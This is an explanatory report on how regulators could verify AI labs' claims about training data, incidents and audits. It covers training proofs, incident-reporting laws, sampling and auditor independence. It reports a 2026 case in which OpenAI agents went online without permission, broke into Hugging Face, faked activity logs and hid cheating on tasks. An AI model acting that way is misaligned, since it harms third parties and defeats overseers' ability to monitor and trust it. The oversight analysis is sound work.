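If a lab does its own training, a regulator has to test the lab's account afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced a way to do this, called *Proof-of-Training-Data*. The lab gives the regulator a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order used, the code and settings, and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The last checkpoint has to be the finished model.

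The inspector could repeat the whole training run and see whether it produces the same model. But a government that did this for every AI developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. The repeated run also wouldn't produce exactly the same model, because chips introduce tiny random differences that build up over a long run.

So the inspector repeats only some *segments*, the stretches between one checkpoint and the next. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the inspector trains on the data that the developer reported for that segment and compares the result with the later checkpoint:

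```
               distance between the inspector's result and the saved model
error  =  -------------------------------------------------------------------
           average distance that the two moved away from the earlier checkpoint
```

If each moved 10 units and they ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a limit that allows for the chips' randomness.

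Researchers had found that earlier proofs of this kind could be forged, so Choi and colleagues added safeguards. The developer must use a hash of the whole dataset to generate both the model's random starting values and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would completely change the order. A developer who has already trained a model therefore can't easily invent a more innocent-looking dataset that would have produced the same model.

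### Testing what the model remembers

Reruns are expensive, so Choi and colleagues also developed a cheap test that inspectors can apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the inspector can calculate:

```
memorisation  =  average loss on text held back from training  -  loss on the passage
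```

Memorisation of passages from the fifth segment should jump at the fifth checkpoint and then gradually fade. If there is no jump, the developer probably didn't train on those passages when it said it did.

The inspector can also estimate how much of the reported data the developer skipped. Suppose the inspector measures the jump for many held-back passages and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. Of the passages the model did train on, perhaps only 1% fall below that level. If the developer skipped half the segment, the share of its reported passages below that level would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%. Dividing this by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% on the share skipped, which in this example is close to the true share of 50%.

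Choi and colleagues tried these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern when they tested models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a public model family. The pattern was clearer in the larger models and weaker towards the end of training.

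Tests for skipped data left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Checking 1% of the passages was enough to consistently distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training. Checking 1% of the passages in every segment takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns.

### Small additions

A developer is more likely to hide data than to invent it, and hidden data is harder to find. Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to one segment of training. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because an inspector can only test passages they know about. But the model's parameters had changed unusually far during that segment, and a rerun with only the reported data produced clearly different parameters. The researchers could detect an addition of just 5% in the same way when it was code from GitHub, which differs from ordinary web text.

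Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or the small additions of data that could give a model a hidden harmful behaviour.

A small addition to a large model's training data can still be a lot of text. If the invented lab divided its 15 trillion tokens into 1,000 segments, each would contain 15 billion. An extra 5% in one segment would be 750 million tokens, or about 6,000 books of 125,000 tokens each. Even if the tests work as well on a model thousands of times larger than GPT-2, which nobody has shown, the lab might add a few thousand books without anyone noticing.

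The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows that data in advance. The inspector has to see the training data, the code and the model, all of which developers guard closely. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the inspector only hashes at first, and later supplying the full files on a secure computer.

### Why an inspector knows less than a voter

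Random reruns resemble the Benaloh challenge, since the lab has to commit to its transcript before it learns which segments the inspector will rerun. But unlike a voter, who knows which choice they entered, the inspector knows only the finished model and depends on the lab to say what data went into it. A rerun can show that the reported data leads to almost the same model, but the remaining difference could come from data that the lab didn't report.

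A single segment can also matter much more than a single ballot. Altering one ballot would hardly ever change the winner of an election, but the lab could put all its undeclared books into one segment. If inspectors reran ten of the lab's 1,000 segments at random, they would have a 1% chance of picking that one. They should therefore use the tests that take little compute on every segment, then rerun the suspicious segments and a few others chosen at random.

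### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A lab could prove that it carried out a training step correctly on a file with a certain hash, while keeping the file and the model secret. But Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they expect to add only about 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

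Before training, the lab would publish a commitment to the dataset, the model's starting values, and a full description of the training procedure. During training, it would also publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. Network taps would hash the traffic between servers, so that the lab couldn't commit to a fictional run while its chips did something else.

The auditor would then choose a step to check. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each number in the result comes from one row and one column. A check of one multiplication would work like this:

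1. The auditor picks random positions in the result, after the lab has committed to it.
2. The lab reloads the model as it was at that step and repeats the calculation.
3. For each position, the lab proves that the row, the column and the result match its earlier commitments.
4. It also proves that the row and column really give that result.

The auditor would receive a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop could check in milliseconds. The proof would reveal roughly how large the model is and how many layers of calculation it has, but none of the numbers. Most of the savings come from checking only a sample. With 4,605 positions sampled, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the result is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20.

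Auditors could look for undeclared data by choosing random inputs from the training run and asking the lab to prove that they came from the committed dataset. If the lab had secretly used ten times as much data as it declared, two such checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. The same chance would take 49 checks if the lab had used 10% extra, and about 92,000 if it had used an extra 750 million tokens among 15 trillion.

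A lab could also prove limited statements about what the data contains, for example that a public filter flags less than a certain share of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that the lab could commit in advance to a limit on its total compute and prove that it stayed within that limit.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built this system, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured how much one requirement, making training exactly repeatable, slows training. The proof works only if every digit matches, and chips normally add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. On eight chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, with the largest slowdown for the longest texts.

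The other figures are projections for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a $100 million training budget. Hashing the intermediate results would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. A mix of large and small checks over the whole run would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version could be ready in about three years, but they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced such a proof for the part of training that calculates how to adjust the parameters, even for a language model with only a million of them. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Their estimate therefore seems optimistic, and they support the word "possible" in their title with an argument but have not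 demonstrated it.

The first version would also cover only part of how companies train their best models. It leaves out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A lab could prove that it used the declared data in the main run and then train the model further on something else. And because auditors would check only a sample of steps, they could easily miss a single bad one. If they checked 1,000 of 100,000 steps, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

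Exact repeatability could be useful well before the proofs are ready. An inspector who is allowed to see the data could rerun a segment of training and expect a perfect match, so even one undeclared book in that segment would cause a mismatch. Large clusters will take more work, because some of the communication between their chips is either unrepeatable or much slower.

### Where the files came from

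Suppose the lab proves that it trained its model on a certain file and nothing else, and the file contains a novel. The lab may have bought the novel from the publisher or downloaded it from a pirate website. If the text is the same, the file's hash, the numbers produced by training, and every proof will be the same too. Better cryptography can't show where the novel came from, because both copies contain the same data.

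The lab could also keep its receipts and log their hashes, but it could forge a receipt before logging it, so evidence of where the data came from has to be supplied by the other party to the transaction.

A publisher that licensed its books to the lab has its own copy of the contract, and can confirm or deny that the deal covered training. But a member of the public who reads the lab's EU summary won't know which publisher to ask, because the lab only has to disclose that it has licences. A regulator could ask the lab for a list of licensors and contact a few of them at random. This would test the lab's claims about its licences, but wouldn't show whether it also used books without one.

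Website owners have server logs that record which crawlers visited and what they fetched. The EU template requires developers to name their crawlers and give the dates, which helps owners use these logs. If a lab reports that its crawler respected requests to stay away, an owner who made such a request can check that claim against the logs. But the logs don't show whether the lab trained on the pages, and a crawler can visit under a false name. The logs also don't help if the lab got the pages from a public collection that someone else compiled.

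Authors and other rights holders know whether they gave permission, but usually not whether a developer used their work. They may become suspicious if a model can reproduce long passages of their work, although it could have learned them from quotations on websites. To find out more, they may have to sue, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify.

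In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta in California in 2023. In its public documentation for the Llama 3 models, Meta said only that the training text came from "publicly available sources". Court documents unsealed in early 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, to use as training data. The authors still lost on the main question in June 2025. The judge ruled that training on their books was fair use, largely because they had produced too little evidence that it harmed their sales.

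Meta's description was arguably accurate, since anyone can download books from a pirate library, but it was too vague for authors to learn what they wanted to know. Under the EU template, Meta might not have had to be clearer. A pirate library would probably count as a public dataset, but a developer must name such a dataset only if it exceeds the 3% limit. For a lab that used 15 trillion tokens of public text, the limit is 450 billion tokens, or about 3.6 million books.

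Lawsuits are also a slow and incomplete way to check. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* waited about a year and a half for those documents to become public, and they could sue only because they already suspected that Meta had used their books. People who don't suspect that their work is in a dataset have no reason to sue.

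## Checking incident counts

If the hypothetical lab reports two serious incidents, a regulator can ask for the files on those two. But the lab is also claiming that there was no third, and it has no files on incidents it never noticed. This makes an incident count harder to confirm than a compute figure or a description of training data.

The count also depends on how hard the lab looked for incidents. Suppose it had 100 incidents one year and noticed 20% of them, then bought better monitoring. The next year it had 80 incidents and noticed 50%. Its count doubled from 20 to 40, even though its models had become safer. A regulator who held the higher count against the lab would give every other lab a reason to monitor less.

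A company can also find uncounted incidents when it reviews old records. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used newer methods to review millions of past training and test runs and found new ways in which the models had cheated on their tasks. Nobody could have counted this cheating before the review.

### What the laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four things:

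- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A *catastrophic risk* becomes real and causes harm. The law uses this term for a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control.
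- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition, but the EU AI Act counts an incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice and one person died, that would probably count as a serious incident in the EU but not in California.

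The deadlines differ too. The EU Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the number of days.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
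| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Under New York's second trigger, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes, staff who have the facts can't put off the deadline by never formally deciding that they had an incident. But in all these rules the deadline runs from when the developer knows something, so a developer that notices nothing has no deadline to meet.

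### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the July attack, and together they give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in, and its monitoring detects them | |
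| 16 July | Publishes news of the attack without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Another alert leads staff to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that both companies have found the same stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and makes contact |
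| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the attack had been public for three days by then. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's later technical report gives an account between these two, in which OpenAI found the credentials and Hugging Face's records then confirmed what they meant.

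Each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had carried them out. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but took a week to connect those records with the attack. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been worse, OpenAI might still have found the credentials on 20 July, but it would have had nothing to compare them with.

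The known extent of the incident kept growing. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. In its technical report of 26 August, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a separate incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

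Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate its safeguards or its response. They could describe the attack in detail but could not have counted similar incidents that year.

People who had all the facts could still count this attack in several ways. It was one campaign, it affected Hugging Face and accounts on four other services, and about 700 agents took part. A company could truthfully report one incident, five or about 700.

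### Why California's count may leave it out

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That fits the definition. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the clauses on weights and loss of control, and nobody has suggested damage close to $1 billion.

The deception clause is less clear. SB 53 excludes incidents during an evaluation only if they involve deception and the test was designed to provoke it, though Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. According to METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tampered with records to hide their cheating. A lawyer could argue that this was deception meant to subvert OpenAI's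 monitoring, but would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and SB 53 provides no way to measure that increase.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied against it. Part of a wider rule remains in the law's chapter on whistleblowers, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the theft of model weights also counts if it damages property, so the same theft could be a critical safety incident in one chapter and not in another.

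From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office holds to its August position, the first summary could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. Readers could not detect the omission from the total, because the summary will be anonymous and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

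OpenAI asked for changes later in August. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI also wants the law to require stronger security throughout development. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, an AI executive warned that the cost of these safeguards could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that they might be necessary.

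Monitoring is the part of the proposal that would do most to make incident counts accurate, because companies would have to look for incidents they now find by luck. But the proposal covers only attacks on third parties, so the count would leave out incidents in which agents read a developer's own secrets. It also asks developers to monitor but sets no deadline for reporting what they find.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Third parties would verify the agreement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*,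 from Wiener's office. The agreement might prevent some incidents, but it wouldn't change which ones a developer has to report.

### A crash report without the worst part

A company can also get the count right and still mislead people about what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

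Cruise reported the crash, so a count of its crashes would have been correct, but its written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued the taxis' permits, said the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash ended when the taxi first stopped. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it.

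The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to a state regulator, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

The recording that exposed the omission came from the taxi's own cameras, and Cruise held it. If Cruise had logged a hash of the full file that night, officials could have checked whether a copy they received later was complete. They would still have had to know there was something to ask for, which they did in this case because the crash happened on a public street and put a woman in hospital.

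### Estimating what is missing from two lists

If people outside the company keep their own list of incidents, a regulator can compare it with the company's list to estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. For example, they catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 30 fish and find that 12 have marks. Since 12 of 30 is 40%, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish, so the lake probably holds about 100.

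For incidents, the company's reports are the first catch and outsiders' reports are the second:

```
total  ≈  company reports × outside reports / reports on both lists
       =  40 × 30 / 12
       =  100
```

The lists contain 58 different incidents, of which 28 are only on the company's, 18 are only on the outsiders' and 12 are on both. If the total is about 100, nobody reported about 42 of them.

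With so few matches, the estimate is rough. If the overlap had been 10 instead of 12, the estimate would have been 120, and with 15 it would have been 80. A standard formula for the error gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 40 incidents the company reported.

Regulators could start building a list of incidents now that doesn't rely on companies' own reports. The California Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

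### When the lists are related

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. This is rarely true, because a dramatic incident tends to attract everyone's attention. Suppose there were really 500 incidents, 20 of them obvious and 480 quiet:

| | Actual number | On the company's list | On the outsiders' list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
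| Obvious incidents | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Quiet incidents | 480 | 24 | 16 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **500** | **40** | **30** | **12** |

These totals are the same as before, so the regulator would again estimate 100 incidents and miss four-fifths of the actual total. Estimating the two kinds separately would help, but the estimate for quiet incidents would then depend on one match or none.

Copying has the same effect. If eight of the 30 outside reports only repeated the company's own announcements, the regulator should remove them. That leaves 22 outside reports, including four matches, and raises the estimate from 100 to 220.

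Lists can also overlap too little. If the company mostly records what happens in its tests and outsiders mostly record what happens to customers, there will be few matches and the estimate will be too high. An incident that leaves no trace outside the company can't appear on the outside list, however many people contribute to it, so the method can't estimate how many such incidents there are.

A company that understood the formula could also cheat. If it waited for the outsiders' list and reported the same 30 incidents, every report would match, and the regulator would calculate a total of 30. To prevent this, the company should have to commit to its list in a log before it sees the outsiders' list. It would still know about incidents already in the news, so the outsiders should keep some of their reports private until the company has committed.

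Finally, someone has to recognise when two reports describe the same incident. Before 20 July, the attack on Hugging Face would have appeared on an outside list as the work of an unknown attacker. It took matching credentials to link it to OpenAI. Lists that leave out such details to protect secrets will produce too few matches, so the regulator needs to see the full reports even if the public doesn't.

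### Drawing a random sample of sessions

A regulator can avoid the problem of related lists by choosing what to examine at random. If the invented lab's models handle a billion user sessions a year, the procedure could go like this:

1. Each day, the lab hashes the full record of every session, builds a tree from the hashes, and logs the tree head and the number of sessions.
2. After that, the regulator draws random session numbers, much as election officials draw ballots for an audit.
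3. The lab hands over those sessions, each with an inclusion proof.
4. Reviewers decide which sessions contain incidents, using a definition that both sides agreed beforehand.
5. They check whether the lab's own list includes the incidents they found.

The lab should log the sessions daily because it would otherwise have months to remove embarrassing ones before committing to the rest.

If one session in 100,000 contains an incident, a sample of 300,000 would contain three on average. The chance of finding none is:

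```
(1 - 1/100,000)^300,000  ≈  0.05
```

So the regulator has a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. The sample size needed for that chance is roughly three divided by the incident rate, so an incident ten times as rare needs a sample of three million.

Finding one incident is much easier than measuring the rate. If the reviewers found three incidents in 300,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. To know the rate to within about 20%, they would need to find around 100 incidents, which would take ten million sessions at the observed rate.

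If the regulator found no incidents in the sample, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, but there could still be almost 10,000 incidents in a billion sessions. If only one of the billion sessions were disastrous, the sample would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The method is therefore best for fairly common failures, such as a model giving dangerous advice when it should have refused.

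The last step of the procedure estimates what share of its incidents the lab notices. If the reviewers found 30 incidents and only 12 were on the lab's list, that share is probably about 40%. This is the same two-list calculation as before, but the reviewers saw a random sample of sessions, so obvious incidents were no more likely than subtle ones to be in it, though reviewers may still overlook the subtle ones. At one incident per 100,000 sessions, reviewers would have to check about three million sessions to find 30.

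### The cost in labour and privacy

If a person needs two minutes to read a session, reading 300,000 sessions would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five people could do in a year. A session in which an agent worked all day would take far longer to read.

AI models could do most of the reading and flag suspicious sessions for people to check. If they caught 80% of incidents, the regulator could make up for the misses by sampling 375,000 sessions instead of 300,000. But to measure that rate, people would have to read many sessions that the models had marked harmless. Safety filters can also block this work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack log with commercial models, their filters rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

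The loss of privacy may be harder to accept. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, and most of the 300,000 sessions would belong to users who had done nothing wrong. The regulator could require reviewers to work on the lab's premises and take nothing away. The lab could also hash each part of a session separately, together with a random number, and then black out names while still letting reviewers check the rest. But reviewers often need context to recognise an incident, and a person's story can identify them without a name. Some business customers also have contracts that forbid the lab to keep their sessions, so those sessions couldn't be in the sample.

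### Sessions that never reached the record

The regulator can't draw a session that the lab left out before computing the day's hashes.

Users could detect some omissions. The lab could give each user a receipt with the hash of their session, and the user could look for it in the log, as voters look for their encrypted votes. If the lab had dropped 2% of sessions at random, 200 users who checked would have about a 98% chance of exposing it. But a lab that wanted to hide incidents would choose which sessions to drop, such as one in which a criminal got help with an attack, and the criminal is unlikely to complain that the session is missing.

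The regulator could also compare the number of logged sessions with customers' bills or with the work the lab's chips did. This comparison might reveal that 5% of the sessions were missing. But the lab could hide 10,000 incidents by dropping only 0.001% of a billion sessions, far less than anyone could detect from chip-hours.

A record of customers' sessions would not have included the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during internal tests. The record would also have to cover training and testing, where no customer has a receipt or bill. The company's own logs may be wrong even if no employee altered them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs. Hugging Face's log of 17,000 actions was better evidence on this point, because OpenAI's staff did not control the system it was on, and it recorded what the agents did there.

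## Auditors, penalties and employees who speak up

When no outside meter or server has recorded what an AI company did, regulators need people who have seen it. Auditors can inspect the company, and employees may already know what happened. But the company usually pays both, so regulators have to consider what either would lose by telling the truth.

### When a company chooses its own auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to agree with the client. If the invented lab's auditor read only the lab's own records and signed the figure of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the log would contain a false claim with valid signatures from both the lab and the auditor.

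Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported the readings to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the readings.

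The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
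4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old arrangement. The results were roughly as follows:

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
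| Repeat readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Under the old arrangement, auditors also preferred numbers that would not attract attention. For soot and dust, they reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Better auditors therefore don't explain the change.

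About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

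The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, but they think the changes depend on one another. For example, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings.

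### Who would audit an AI company?

Illinois has chosen an arrangement close to Gujarat's old one. When its yearly audits begin in 2028, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. As safeguards, the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the auditor will still want next year's contract, and the law doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

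Auditors in Illinois will have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may make them read these on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy.

The audit may also leave out incident counts. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's compliance with the whole Act, but the audit clause refers only to the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk. Incident reports come under a different section. Another clause seems to assume that audits cover them, so a court may have to decide. If audits exclude incident reports, an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for identifying incidents without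 checking whether it reported them all.

California leaves more to the developer. Under SB 53, the company decides whether to bring in outside evaluators, whom to choose and what to show them, then reports how far they were involved. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 advice to the state by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, calls for stronger evaluation and for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This seems necessary because the state's emergency office mostly receives summaries and would need outside evidence to check them.

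The European Commission can choose a model's evaluators itself, rather than leaving the choice to the developer. But it started with few staff for this, and it evaluates a model only if it can't get the information it needs from documents. Nobody routinely repeats its tests, although a developer can challenge a fine in court. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also arrange independent evaluations themselves, at least if they can find qualified assessors, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

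A regulator could copy Gujarat's repeat visits by sending a second team to redo a random fifth of an AI auditor's work. This would work well for test scores, chip counts and meter readings, but less well for judging whether a company managed a risk adequately, because two honest auditors could disagree. The second team would also need to collect its own evidence, just as the engineering colleges took fresh samples of air and water.

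### How much an audit can find

Even an independent auditor can miss a lie if the company controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI auditing institute AVERI, propose four *assurance levels* to tell readers how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of the model, company statements, a few interviews | Hidden training runs and any deliberate concealment |
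| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute records, wider interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, constant monitoring, compute accounting | Tampered monitoring or hardware, and collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

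The invented lab's false compute figure would probably survive an audit at level 1, where auditors take most company statements at face value. At level 2, they might catch a careless lie by comparing the figure with training logs and asking staff about it, but they would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. If the lab had also hidden its second model, auditors could expect to find it only at level 3.

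Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. So the audits they recommend for now could improve safety practices and catch sloppy work, but a regulator could not rely on them to rule out other large training runs.

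Brundage and colleagues also want to reduce companies' influence over their auditors. Developers now negotiate a separate contract for each outside assessment and can influence its timing, its scope and what the assessors publish. Assessors who criticise a company may worry about losing access to its next model. At level 3, the money for audits would have to come from someone other than the company, and an oversight body could read the full reports and inspect the audit itself. At level 4, the audit teams would be chosen independently of one another. The money could come from, for example, insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best.

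They do say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can. That would help with negative claims, because a company could no longer benefit from withholding records that might contradict it.

### Do the fines outweigh the gains?

Once a regulator has outside evidence, a tamper-evident log can help it punish a developer for a false statement. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. But according to AGORA's copy of the law, the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A case could therefore depend on what the developer knew when it made the statement.

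Suppose a developer logs a hash of every internal test report on the day staff finish it. In May it announces that its tests found no sign of the model evading monitoring. A year later, an employee gives investigators a test report describing such signs, and its hash matches an entry from April. The developer can't say that the employee invented the report afterwards, or that the result came in after the announcement. It could still argue that whoever wrote the announcement hadn't read the report.

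Whether the threat of a fine prevents the lie depends on the same condition as an oracle's bond: the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed the gain. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. An analysis from the California Legislature lists the reduction from $10 million among the changes to the bill. Illinois allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. In the EU, the limit of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to $1.8 billion for a company with a turnover of $60 billion. The maximum fines would deter gains up to these amounts:

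| Chance of having to pay | One violation of SB 53 | EU fine on a $60 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $1.8 billion |
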